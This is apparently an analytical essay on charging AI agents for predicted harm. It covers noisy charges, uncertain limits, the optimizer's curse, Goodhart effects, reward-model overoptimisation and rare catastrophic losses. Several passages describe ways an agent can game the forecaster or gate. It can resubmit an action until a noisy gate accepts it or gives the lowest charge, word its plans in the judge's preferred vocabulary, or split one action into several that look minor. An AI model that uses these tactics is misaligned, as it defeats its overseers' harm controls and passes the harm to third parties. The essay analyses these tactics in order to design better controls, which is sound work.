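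Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to American fuel-economy rules. They compare the laboratory ratings that the rules have used since 1978 with the more accurate ratings that replaced them on consumer labels in 2008. The old ratings understated a car's lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average, and by $500 to $4,250 for individual models. The R² is still above 0.97, because the noise that remains after correcting for the average error is small compared with the differences between cars. A regulator who made that correction would lose less than 3% of the possible improvement, but one who took the old ratings at face value could lose much more.

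The rules also leave out how far people drive each model before scrapping it. Two models with the same rating can have very different lifetime emissions, and the rating accounts for only 29% of the variation in those emissions, so even a perfect laboratory test would leave most of the problem unsolved. In another application, electricity tariffs had to be fairly complex to achieve even half of what hourly prices would.

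A system that charges the same amount for every database deletion could make a similar mistake. Its estimate of the average damage might be excellent, but some deletions remove temporary files and others remove the only copy of a customer's records. Checking whether a backup exists would probably improve the charge more than refining the average would.

A designer could calculate R² from records of past charges and harms, but the result will understate the forecaster's accuracy when harm depends partly on chance. In the example with 5% and 15% risks of losing $1,000, even a forecaster that knew both risks exactly would have an R² of less than 0.03 against individual outcomes, because nearly all the variation comes from luck. Jacobsen and colleagues show how to scale R² up to correct for this when the amount of random variation in the measured harm is known. R² also becomes unreliable if actions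 with similar errors are close substitutes, since the agent may respond to a charge by switching between them.

### Agents that dislike risk

Unpredictable noise in a later charge affects an agent that dislikes risk. Such an agent would rather pay $100 for certain than face an even chance of $50 or $150. The extra amount it would pay to avoid the gamble is its risk premium, which for modest risks is roughly:

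risk premium ≈ ½ × *r* × σ²

Here *r* measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. If *r* is 0.01 per dollar and the charge varies by $50 either way, the premium is $12.50. The agent behaves as if the charge were $112.50 and passes up about 62 beneficial actions in the running example, which costs society about $390.

The designer could restore the right decisions by lowering the average charge to $87.50. Polinsky and Shavell make a related point about fines in their dictionary entry. An authority that catches fewer offenders and fines them more can keep deterrence the same while collecting less on average, because offenders also dislike the added risk. The lost revenue reflects how much that risk bothers them, and it can exceed the savings on enforcement. It is less clear that anyone suffers from the risk when an AI agent is charged, though the owner might if it had to hold money in reserve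 for large bills.

Noise could also weaken deterrence. If the agent's account holds only $120 and nobody else covers the shortfall, an even chance of a $20 or a $180 charge costs it $70 on average, although the charges average $100. A risk-seeking agent would also be deterred less by a variable charge than by a fixed one with the same average. None of this applies to noise in a posted charge, because the agent knows the charge before it decides.

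### Paying only when the authority finds fault

Unpredictable noise can distort the choices of even a risk-neutral agent if the agent doesn't pay every time it acts. Suppose the authority charges for an action only when it judges the harm to exceed the gain. It observes the gain correctly, but its estimate of the $100 harm is equally likely to be $80 or $120. An agent that would gain $90 pays nothing if the estimate is $80 and pays $120 if it is $120. The agent expects to pay $60, so it acts, and society loses $10.

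In the running example, the agent takes all 100 actions with gains between $80 and $100. The loss is again $1,000, but this time it comes entirely from under-deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell's 1993 paper shows that the agent's expected payment never exceeds the true harm. If the agent were charged the estimated harm every time, it would pay the true harm on average, and skipping some of those charges can only lower that average. This kind of noise therefore never deters a beneficial action.

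That conclusion depends on the agent having only two options, to act or not to act. If it can also choose how much to do, it can reduce its chance of being found at fault by doing less, so noise can make it too cautious.

### A limit the agent has to guess

Calfee and Craswell (1985) study this possibility in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their main subject is law, where a rule may require "reasonable" care and nobody knows exactly what a court will consider reasonable. An AI agent could face the same problem if its instructions forbid collecting "excessive" data and a reviewer decides afterwards how much was excessive.

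Let *x* be the scale of the activity, such as the number of batches of customer records that an agent copies for a task. The agent gains *B*(*x*) and others suffer an expected harm of *L*(*x*). One more unit adds *B*′(*x*) to the gain and *L*′(*x*) to the expected harm. At the best scale for society, *x*\*, these two amounts are equal, so *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*).

An agent is charged for the whole harm only if it exceeds the limit. If it knows that the limit is *x*\*, it goes exactly that far, because stopping short would forgo gains that carry no charge, and going further would make it liable for harm that rises faster than its gain.

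Now suppose the agent learns the limit only after acting. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the limit turns out to be below *x*. The agent's expected profit is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*), and one more unit changes it by:

*B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*)

At the best scale, *B*′ equals *L*′, which leaves:

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

The first term is the part of the extra harm that the agent expects not to pay for. An extra unit does *L*′ of harm, and with probability 1 − *F* the agent is within the limit and pays nothing. This encourages it to do too much. The second term is the increase in the expected charge because the agent is more likely to be caught over the limit. An extra unit raises that probability by *F*′, and crossing the limit makes the agent liable for the whole of *L*, including the harm from earlier units. This encourages it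 to do less. The agent does too much if the total is positive and too little if it is negative.

Suppose *L* is $100 and *L*′ is $10 at the best scale, and the limit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that scale. The limit is equally likely to fall on either side, so *F* is ½ and the first term is $5. The height of the curve at its centre is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, *s*, so the second term is about $40/*s*. The two terms are equal when *s* is about 8. The agent is too cautious if *s* is smaller than that and not cautious enough if it is larger.

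How far the agent moves depends on how the gains and harms change with scale. If *x* batches gain 20*x* − *x*²/4 dollars and do *x*²/4 dollars of harm, the best scale is 20 batches, which gain $300 and do $100 of harm.

| Standard deviation of the limit (batches) | First term minus second | Batches the agent copies | Its expected payment | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0 | $0 | $200.0 |
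| 0.5 | −$75 | 19.0 | $2 | $199.5 |
| 2 | −$15 | 18.0 | $13 | $197.9 |
| 4 | −$5 | 18.3 | $29 | $198.6 |
| 8 | $0 | 20.0 | $50 | $200.0 |
| 12 | +$2 | 21.2 | $60 | $199.3 |

The condition gives the direction of the error but not its size. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the pressure to hold back is strongest at the best scale, but the agent avoids it by copying one fewer batch. The most cautious agent in the table faces a standard deviation of 2.

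The agent's owner loses more from an unclear limit than society does. With a standard deviation of 8, the agent copies the right amount but expects to pay $50, compared with nothing when the limit is clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that an agent can recover little of such losses by adjusting its behaviour. They use this to explain why large companies are willing to accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. Calfee and Craswell show that a dislike of risk pushes an agent further towards caution.

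Calfee and Craswell show that even an unbiased limit can distort behaviour, whereas earlier writers had suggested that errors in a legal standard matter only if they are biased. Suppose every batch does the same harm, so that *L* equals *x*\* times *L*′. The two terms in the condition are then ½ and *x*\* times the height of the curve at *x*\*. If the limit can't be negative, half of the probability lies between zero and *x*\*. If the curve also peaks at *x*\*, a rectangle of that height between zero and *x*\* has an area of at least ½. That area is the second term, which is therefore at least as large as the first, so the agent never has a reason to go beyond *x*\*.

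### What the agent pays for crossing the limit

The jump in the bill at the limit pushes the agent towards caution. If the agent pays only for the harm beyond the limit, a small overstep costs almost nothing and the second term disappears. The first term remains, at $5 in the example whatever the spread, so an uncertain limit then always leads the agent to do too much.

Kaplow notes the legal scholar Marcel Kahan's argument that the jump depends on how the law treats causation. There is no jump if a careless person is liable only for the harm that care would have prevented. An AI agent's designer settles this by choosing the safe default. An agent that crosses the limit is charged for all the harm if the default is to copy nothing, but only for the harm from the excess copying if the default is to copy as much as the limit allows.

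The usual remedy for missed charges, dividing the charge by the probability of paying it, works only in the second case. Here it would double the charge, because the agent pays half the time at the best scale. When the agent owes for the whole harm, Calfee and Craswell's formula gives a different multiplier:

*L*′ / (*FL*′ + *F*′*L*)

In the example, this comes to 0.4 for a standard deviation of 2, about 0.67 for 4 and 1.2 for 12. Doubling the charge at a standard deviation of 4 would make an overcautious agent even more cautious. The designer could also leave the charge alone and centre the limit on 22.9 batches instead of 20; the agent would then copy 20.

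These corrections require the designer to know how uncertain the limit is, but Calfee and Craswell also describe a scheme that doesn't. An agent pays for any harm above the limit and receives a refund for the amount by which its harm falls below it. Each extra batch then raises the agent's charge or reduces its refund by exactly the harm it adds, wherever the limit turns out to be. Courts would find this expensive because they would have to deal with everyone who obeyed the law, but a gate that already examines every action could do it easily. However, the scheme is equivalent to charging the agent for the whole harm and paying it a lump sum, so a designer who can estimate the harm at every scale hardly needs the limit.

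### Limits that block the action

Many gates have no charge and refuse any request that exceeds the limit. The agent then risks losing its own gain instead of being charged for the harm, and its expected profit is [1 − *F*(*x*)]*B*(*x*). With the same gains and harms and a standard deviation of 4, it asks for 15 batches, and the gate refuses about one request in ten. The average net benefit is $168, compared with $198.6 when the agent pays for crossing the limit. No request, even from a more obedient agent, can raise that average above about $170, because a refusal prevents the beneficial copying along with the harmful.

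Letting the agent try again helps if the limit stays the same between attempts. The agent can reduce its request until the gate accepts it, so it copies exactly as much as the limit allows. This raises the average net benefit to about $192. The remaining $8 loss is half the variance of the limit, because the agent now sees the error and acts on it, as it does with a noisy posted charge. But if the gate draws a new random limit for each attempt, the agent can repeat an excessive request until the gate accepts it.

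## Agents that search for the cheapest-looking action

An agent can usually reach its goal in more than one way. A purchasing agent might place the same order through different suppliers, at different times or in a different sequence of steps. If the forecaster assesses each version separately, some charges will be too low, and the agent will prefer those versions.

Suppose an action would gain the agent $90 and do $100 of harm, so the agent should refrain. The forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20. If the action has only one version, the charge exceeds $90 and deters the agent 69% of the time. If it has ten equally harmful versions with independent errors, the agent refrains only when all ten charges exceed $90, which has a probability of 0.6915 to the tenth power, or 2.5%.

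| Versions | Average lowest charge | Chance that the agent refrains | Loss per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 69% | $1,000 |
| 3 | $83 | 33% | $1,280 |
| 10 | $69 | 2.5% | $2,710 |
| 100 | $50 | almost zero | $6,470 |

The last column applies the bias-plus-variance formula to the running example, where the gains run from $0 to $200. With ten versions, the lowest charge is about $31 too low on average, and its standard deviation is about $12, which is smaller than that of a single forecast. Almost all of the loss now comes from under-deterrence, compared with half when there is only one version.

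An agent can benefit from the forecaster's mistakes without knowing about them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a system can exploit a flawed score simply by keeping whatever scores well. An agent charged for predicted harm only has to prefer lower charges, as the designer intends. If the forecaster is a language model that gives a new answer each time, the agent may not even need different versions of an action, since it can submit the same one repeatedly and use the lowest charge.

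### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

To prove this, let A be the version with the lowest charge and B the version that does the least harm. A's charge is no higher than B's, and A's harm is no lower than B's, so A's error, its charge minus its harm, can't be greater than B's. The forecasts don't affect which version is B, so B's error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or less, and it averages less than zero if errors ever change which version has the lowest charge. This holds for any distribution of errors, whether or not they are independent.

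*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. Hu and Tang study AI systems that propose changes to their own instructions, score each change on a small set of test questions and keep the best one if it beats the current version. The same mathematics applies to an agent choosing the lowest charge.

Suppose the true harms of the versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *d*, and each forecast has its own independent error with standard deviation σ. The charges then have a standard deviation of √(*d*² + σ²), and the lowest lies on average κ times that amount below the mean. Here κ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An unusually low charge reflects partly low harm and partly error, in proportion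 to their variances. The part due to error is:

average undercharge = κ × σ² / √(*d*² + σ²)

The rest, κ × *d*² / √(*d*² + σ²), is a real reduction in harm. In the ten-version example, all versions do the same harm, so *d* is zero and the undercharge is 1.54 × $20, or about $31.

### Acting only when the charge looks low enough

The formula describes the version with the lowest charge, whether or not the agent uses it. But the agent acts only when its gain exceeds the charge, and this selects for low charges a second time. Hu and Tang describe a single proposed change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. The change's measured effect is right on average, but when the system accepts the change, the measurement makes it look better than it is by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

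Suppose an action has only one version, with a gain of $80 and a harm of $100. The charge averages $100, but the agent acts only when the charge is below $80, which happens 16% of the time. When it acts, it pays $69.50 on average. With more versions to choose from, acting only when the charge is below the gain has less effect on the average charge, because the agent nearly always acts. In the ten-version example, this selection lowers the average charge by less than a dollar.

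An auditor who looked only at completed actions would therefore find the charges too low even if the forecaster had no bias. The records would also make the actions look worthwhile. In the ten-version example, each time the agent acts, it has about $21 left after paying the charge, while society loses $10. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposed change is equally harmful and the system draws fresh test questions each time, its performance steadily declines even though each accepted change appears to be an improvement.

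The predictions were fairly accurate on average. In 72 cases where Qwen language models accepted a change to their original instructions, a 16-question test overstated the benefit by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. In one task, the overstatement was 12.9 points instead of the predicted 7.0.

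### Errors that all versions share

Independent errors are the worst case for the designer when an agent searches for the lowest charge. If a forecaster underestimates the harm of unsolicited email, it will probably underestimate the harm of every version of a mailing, so the errors in the ten charges will be correlated. If the ten equally harmful versions have exactly the same error, they carry the same charge, and the agent refrains 69% of the time, just as it would with only one version.

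Now suppose half of the error variance comes from an error that all versions share and half from errors specific to each version. The lowest of ten charges then averages $78 instead of $69, and the agent refrains about 24% of the time. This split may be realistic for close variants. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where the candidates were rewrites of one instruction, each candidate's own error made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance.

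A shared error still distorts the charge, though. If the forecaster underestimates the harm from each mailing by $20, the agent is charged $20 too little each time. An agent that can choose between email, telephone calls and advertisements can search across them for the one whose harm the forecaster underestimates most. So a shared error limits what the agent gains from rewording or rearranging one plan, but the agent can still gain by switching to a different plan.

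### When search does no damage

A charge is supposed to steer the agent towards less harmful versions of an action. The agent finds these versions by searching, so searching can benefit society even when the final charge is too low.

Suppose the harms of the versions vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $20, equal to that of the forecast errors. On average, the agent is then charged about $56 for the cheapest-looking of ten versions, which does about $78 of harm. The undercharge is $22, but search has also reduced the harm by $22. Over the 1,000 opportunities, choosing from ten versions of each action instead of considering only one raises the net benefit from $25,000 to about $35,900. When all versions do the same harm, the same search lowers the net benefit from $24,000 to about $22,300.

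In this example, searching through ten versions benefits society if the standard deviation of the true harms exceeds about $6.50, roughly a third of the standard deviation of the forecast errors. For a hundred versions, the threshold is about $9. Reducing the errors makes search much safer. If the standard deviation is $5 for the errors and $20 for the harms, choosing from ten versions cuts the harm by $30 and leaves the charge less than $2 too low.

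The undercharge shrinks as the real differences between options grow. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows this with simulations of a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced. The figures below convert their results to dollars, assuming noise with a standard deviation of $20.

| Difference in harm between neighbouring versions | Average undercharge | Chance of choosing the least harmful version |
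|---|---|---|
| $0 | $17.00 | 33% |
| $20 | $10.80 | 73% |
| $40 | $4.20 | 92% |
| $60 | $1.40 | 98% |

The correction matters to anyone relying on this effect, because the curse fades more slowly than the original paper reported. A simulation error made the paper's figure for a $20 difference too low, equivalent to an undercharge of only $4.40.

Search is also harmless when the agent pays after acting and can't predict the charge, because it has no low forecasts to choose from. If the gain is far below the harm, normally distributed forecast errors rarely make the action look worthwhile. For example, if an action gains the agent $20 and has ten versions that each do $100 of harm, forecast errors with a standard deviation of $20 make at least one version look worthwhile about once in 3,000 times.

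### Why the shape of the error matters

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that a forecaster completely overlooks the harm of one version in 100, charging nothing for it, and charges about 1% too much for the other 99. Its forecasts are still right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of about $10, half that of the normally distributed errors used so far.

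The table compares the two forecasters when the true harms of the versions vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $20.

| Versions searched | Harm of the cheapest-looking version, normal errors | Harm of the cheapest-looking version, occasional misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $78 | $72 |
| 100 | $65 | $82 |
| 1,000 | $54 | $100 |

With ten versions, the forecaster that occasionally misses the harm does better, because there is only a 10% chance that it has missed the harm in any of them. With a thousand, it has almost certainly missed the harm in several. The agent picks one of those, which is no less harmful than an average version, so the search has only found a forecasting mistake. The misses also let through actions with hardly any benefit. An action that gains $20 now gets through 10% of the time with ten versions and 63% of the time with a hundred.

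A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting options with very high scores, when each score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is thinner than an exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, that average eventually falls back to what it would be without selection.

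Under normal distributions, a very low charge usually results from a fairly low harm combined with a fairly large error. Under heavy-tailed errors, one enormous error is a more likely cause, so the charge gives almost no information about the harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the same pattern in more detail. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When the true value is confined to a fixed range and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, increasing selection first raises the true value, then lowers it sharply, and finally returns it to the unselected average. With exponential errors, the true value rises and then stays level.

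They suggest a rough rule for how strict selection can be before it may become counterproductive. If scores and true values have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14%, roughly the best of seven, may do harm. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't suit every heavy-tailed case. When the true values also follow a power law, the damage can begin only at much stricter selection, and if their tail is thicker than the error's, even very strict selection works well.

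A designer therefore needs to compare the tail of the forecast errors with the tail of the real differences in harm between versions of an action. Those differences are often limited because a version usually can't do less harm than the safe default. Once an agent has found a nearly harmless version, further search can lower the predicted harm only by finding versions whose harm is underestimated.

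### When errors go with harm

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the true harm. An agent's more harmful plans may well be harder to assess, perhaps because they involve more steps. If the forecast falls short by another $15 for each extra $10 of harm, the charge drops by $5 each time. The cheapest-looking versions then tend to be the most harmful ones, even without heavy tails.

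*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It shows that with normal distributions, stricter selection still finds better options if the true values vary more than the errors. The example just given doesn't meet this condition, because its errors vary more than its harms. When the condition is met, the scores gradually lose their usefulness for ranking the selected options, but the options keep improving, so the paper calls this case "benign".

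They also construct an example in which large power-law errors occur mostly when the true value is low. Stricter selection then drives the true value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because an extreme error of a given size then implies an even lower true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the damage can be unlimited. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but the most extreme errors become more likely as the true value gets worse. A forecaster could therefore pass tests of bias and variance at every level of harm and still lead a searching agent to the worst actions.

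In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on both papers to argue that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that the developer's real goal can't be written down, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or tell in advance when optimisation will start to do damage. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

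The argument is weaker for a charge on a specific kind of harm. An owner can find out how much money a bad order lost, or how many customer records a deletion destroyed, and compare the result with the forecast. For common harms, these comparisons would show how often the forecaster makes very large mistakes. They would show much less about harms that occur once in 10,000 actions, or harms nobody connects to the agent.

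### Overoptimising a learned score

An agent can also exploit forecast errors during training. If training rewards it for its gain minus the charge, it will gradually take more of the actions whose harm the forecaster underestimates. Researchers first studied this problem in reward models, which learn to predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers.

The best-known early demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They found that as optimisation against a reward model continues, the model's score keeps rising, while true performance improves at first and then declines. According to Wahi's summary of a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, when the best-scoring of many answers is chosen, true performance can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

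More recently, Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a language model's instructions, without retraining the model, and returns the version that scores best on a set of validation questions. With only 16 validation questions, the reported gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 percentage points, but the real gain on 600 separate questions was 19.2. When GEPA started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

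This fits the optimizer's curse, because a system that starts from good instructions has fewer real improvements left to find, so more of the apparent gain is error. But actual performance didn't collapse as it did in the earlier reward-model work. The error in a short test's scores is bounded, and here search mostly exaggerated gains that were real or negligible.

Wahi also gives an example closer to an agent that makes an action look harmless. An AI judge approved 23.1% of a defect-finding system's explanations before the system's instruction was revised and 80.0% afterward. The revised instruction raised approval by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. An agent that describes its own plans to a forecaster could lower its charges in the same way, or by splitting one action into several that look minor.

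Developers often try to limit overoptimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this works if the errors in the score are thin-tailed and independent of the true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score without becoming more useful. It only has to produce an answer with an enormous error occasionally, so its behaviour hardly changes.

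In tests of two publicly available reward models, the scores looked mostly thin-tailed, although results for one model on random text were ambiguous. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors but don't prove it, and harm forecasts could differ.

Kwa and colleagues also note that a reward with a fixed upper limit prevents the worst outcome. A charge that can't fall below zero has a similar limit, because the agent can't save more than the correct charge by finding a version of the action whose harm the forecaster overlooks. The agent can save at most $100 when the correct charge is $100, but the limit gives little protection when the harm is $1 million.

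## Rare and severe harms

Suppose the $100 of expected harm in the running example comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance that each action costs other people $1 million, and the action otherwise does no harm. The right charge is still $100, and the same 500 actions are still worth taking. But the forecaster now has to estimate a very small probability, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

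If the forecaster puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the charge is $10. The agent then takes 450 actions it should forgo, each with a gain between $10 and $100. Society loses an average of $45 on each, or $20,250 in all. If the forecaster puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the charge is $1,000, which is more than any action gains. The agent does nothing, and society loses the whole $25,000.

The two mistakes cost similar amounts only because the expected harm is about as large as the gains. If the disaster would instead cost $1 billion, the expected harm is $100,000 per action, and no action is worth taking. But if the charge stays at $100, perhaps because the forecaster never considered a loss above $1 million, the agent takes 500 actions. Those actions produce $75,000 in gains and $50 million in expected harm. The net loss is about 2,000 times the $25,000 that an excessive charge could cost in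 the original example.

Even so, there is a 95% chance that none of those 500 actions leads to a disaster. The owner would then see a $75,000 gain and no harm, with no sign in the records that the charge was a thousand times too low.

### Why ordinary scores miss the error

The most common way to grade a forecaster is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the forecaster's expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by:

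extra Brier penalty = (*q* − *p*)²

If the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 has a squared error of (0.00001 − 0.0001)², or about 8 billionths. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 has a squared error of about 800 billionths. The score therefore penalises the overestimate a hundred times as heavily, although the two mistakes do society similar amounts of harm.

Both penalties are tiny compared with the differences between good forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. That gap is about two million times the penalty for the underestimate.

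The score leaves out the size of the harm. In the running example, an error in the charge costs society its square divided by 400, as long as the charge stays within the range of the gains. The error in the charge is the error in the probability multiplied by the loss, *L*, so:

loss per opportunity = (*q* − *p*)² × *L*² / 400

With *L* at $1 million, the Brier penalty is multiplied by 2.5 billion, which turns 8.1 in a billion into $20.25.

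A low Brier score is also easy to get when the event is rare. A forecaster who gives every action a zero chance of disaster has a nearly perfect expected score of 0.0001, and its charges are all zero. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, makes the general point that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model knows about a particular question, so it compares the models with a reference forecast that uses only the base rate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. A designer who picks the forecaster with the best average score will therefore mostly select for skill on questions with near-even odds.

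Calibration checks can also miss errors in forecasts of rare events. They usually group forecasts into ranges and compare the forecasts in each range with how often the events happened. If the lowest range runs from 0% to 10%, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are grouped with many forecasts of 5%, which will dominate the result. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites a demonstration that forecasts can pass the standard checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. Tests of the tails often leave out the rarest events. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) checks the tails of time-series models at the 10% and 90% points of their forecasts, and recommends that future work use 0.1% and 99.9%. An event with a 0.1% chance is still ten times as likely as the disaster in the running example.

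The *logarithmic score* is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gave an event almost no chance receives a large penalty if it happens.

| Forecast | Charge | Loss per 1,000 opportunities | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $20,250 | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |
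| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | $100 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $25,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |

The underestimate makes the expected logarithmic score about 14% worse than a perfect forecaster's, but the expected Brier score only 0.008% worse. The penalties for the two mistakes differ by a factor of five under the logarithmic score, compared with a hundred under the Brier score.

The logarithmic score's sensitivity makes it vulnerable to bad records. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that when a constant share of the recorded outcomes is wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by never forecasting below some minimum probability than by reporting the true probability. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, the records will show about 11 disasters per 10,000 actions instead of one, and an agent whose forecaster learns from them will be charged about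 $1,100 per action instead of $100.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Neither score reveals an underestimate until a disaster happens. After every uneventful action, a forecaster who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 scores slightly better than one who correctly put it at 1 in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 actions will pass without a disaster, and the mistaken forecaster will then have the better record.

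The chance of no disaster in *n* actions is 0.9999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 actions, so the system needs that many for a 95% chance of observing at least one disaster. On average, those 30,000 actions will do $3 million of harm.

A single disaster wouldn't show which forecast is right either. In 30,000 actions, a 1-in-10,000 risk produces three disasters on average. The chance of exactly one is 15% at that risk and 22% at a risk of 1 in 100,000, so a single disaster would slightly favour the mistaken forecast of 1 in 100,000. The forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 would get no evidence from the agent, because the charge based on that forecast stops every action.

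### Losses with an unstable average

So far, every disaster has cost the same amount. Suppose instead that losses can be larger, and that each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer. A $1 million loss has a 1-in-10,000 chance, a $10 million loss a 1-in-100,000 chance, and so on. Each size adds $100 to the expected harm, so the agent is charged $100 if the forecast stops at $1 million and $300 if it continues to $100 million. If there is no limit to how large a loss can be, the expected harm is infinite.

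If each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 20 times rarer, the contributions to average harm per action are $100, $50, $25 and so on, for a total of $200. The average is now finite, but it is hard to estimate from experience. A record of 100,000 actions has a 59% chance of containing no loss above $1 million, and the recorded harm then averages about $100 per action, half the true figure. A single $100 million loss would raise the recorded average by $1,000. Because the variance of these losses is infinite, the usual margin of error is not a useful guide to how far the recorded average may be from the true one.

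Real losses have some limit, but it may be hard to establish for an agent with access to payment systems or public infrastructure. The charge can then depend more on the largest loss the forecaster is willing to consider than on the records.

### Losses the agent can't pay

An agent that pays after the harm can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning that their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. In a 2005 model, Shavell finds that people with enough assets to cover the harm make the right choices, while people with too few engage in the risky activity too often.

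Suppose an agent's account holds $50,000 and nobody else is liable. Even with a perfect forecast, the agent expects to pay $5 instead of $100 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million loss. It takes 975 of the 1,000 actions, and society loses about $22,600. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the agent still expects to pay $5 per action, but the total expected harm from its actions rises to $97.5 million.

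Charging before the action largely avoids this problem, because the agent pays a small bill instead of facing a small chance of a bill it can't pay. An agent with $50,000 can pay a $100 charge. However, the gate must refuse any agent that can't pay in full. If an account holds $60 and the gate accepts that, the effective charge for $100 of predicted harm is $60.

Governments often require people and firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance instead. Requiring every agent's owner to hold $1 million would make the threat of later liability real. But Shavell (2004) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can undesirably exclude people with few assets. For example, a small firm with less than $1 million could not use an agent whose actions each gain $150 and do $100 of expected harm.

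Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people, but its effect depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell concludes that it tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens those incentives when they can't. If an insurer examined each action and asked for a $100 premium, that premium would in effect be the charge, whereas a flat annual premium would give the agent no reason to refrain from any particular action. The insurer would still have to forecast the same rare disaster in both cases.

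Limited assets can also make someone too careful. If a dollar spent on precautions comes out of money the injurer would lose in an accident anyway, the precautions cost him less than a dollar. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this is possible when precautions make an accident less likely, but never when they only make it less severe. The effect is negligible for rare disasters, because with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, a dollar of precautions still costs 99.99 cents.

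### Forecasters' record on rare events

Language models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which models assign probabilities to future events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models and searches for recent information. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

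The human forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison are out of date. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects that their forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute acknowledges this and adds that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

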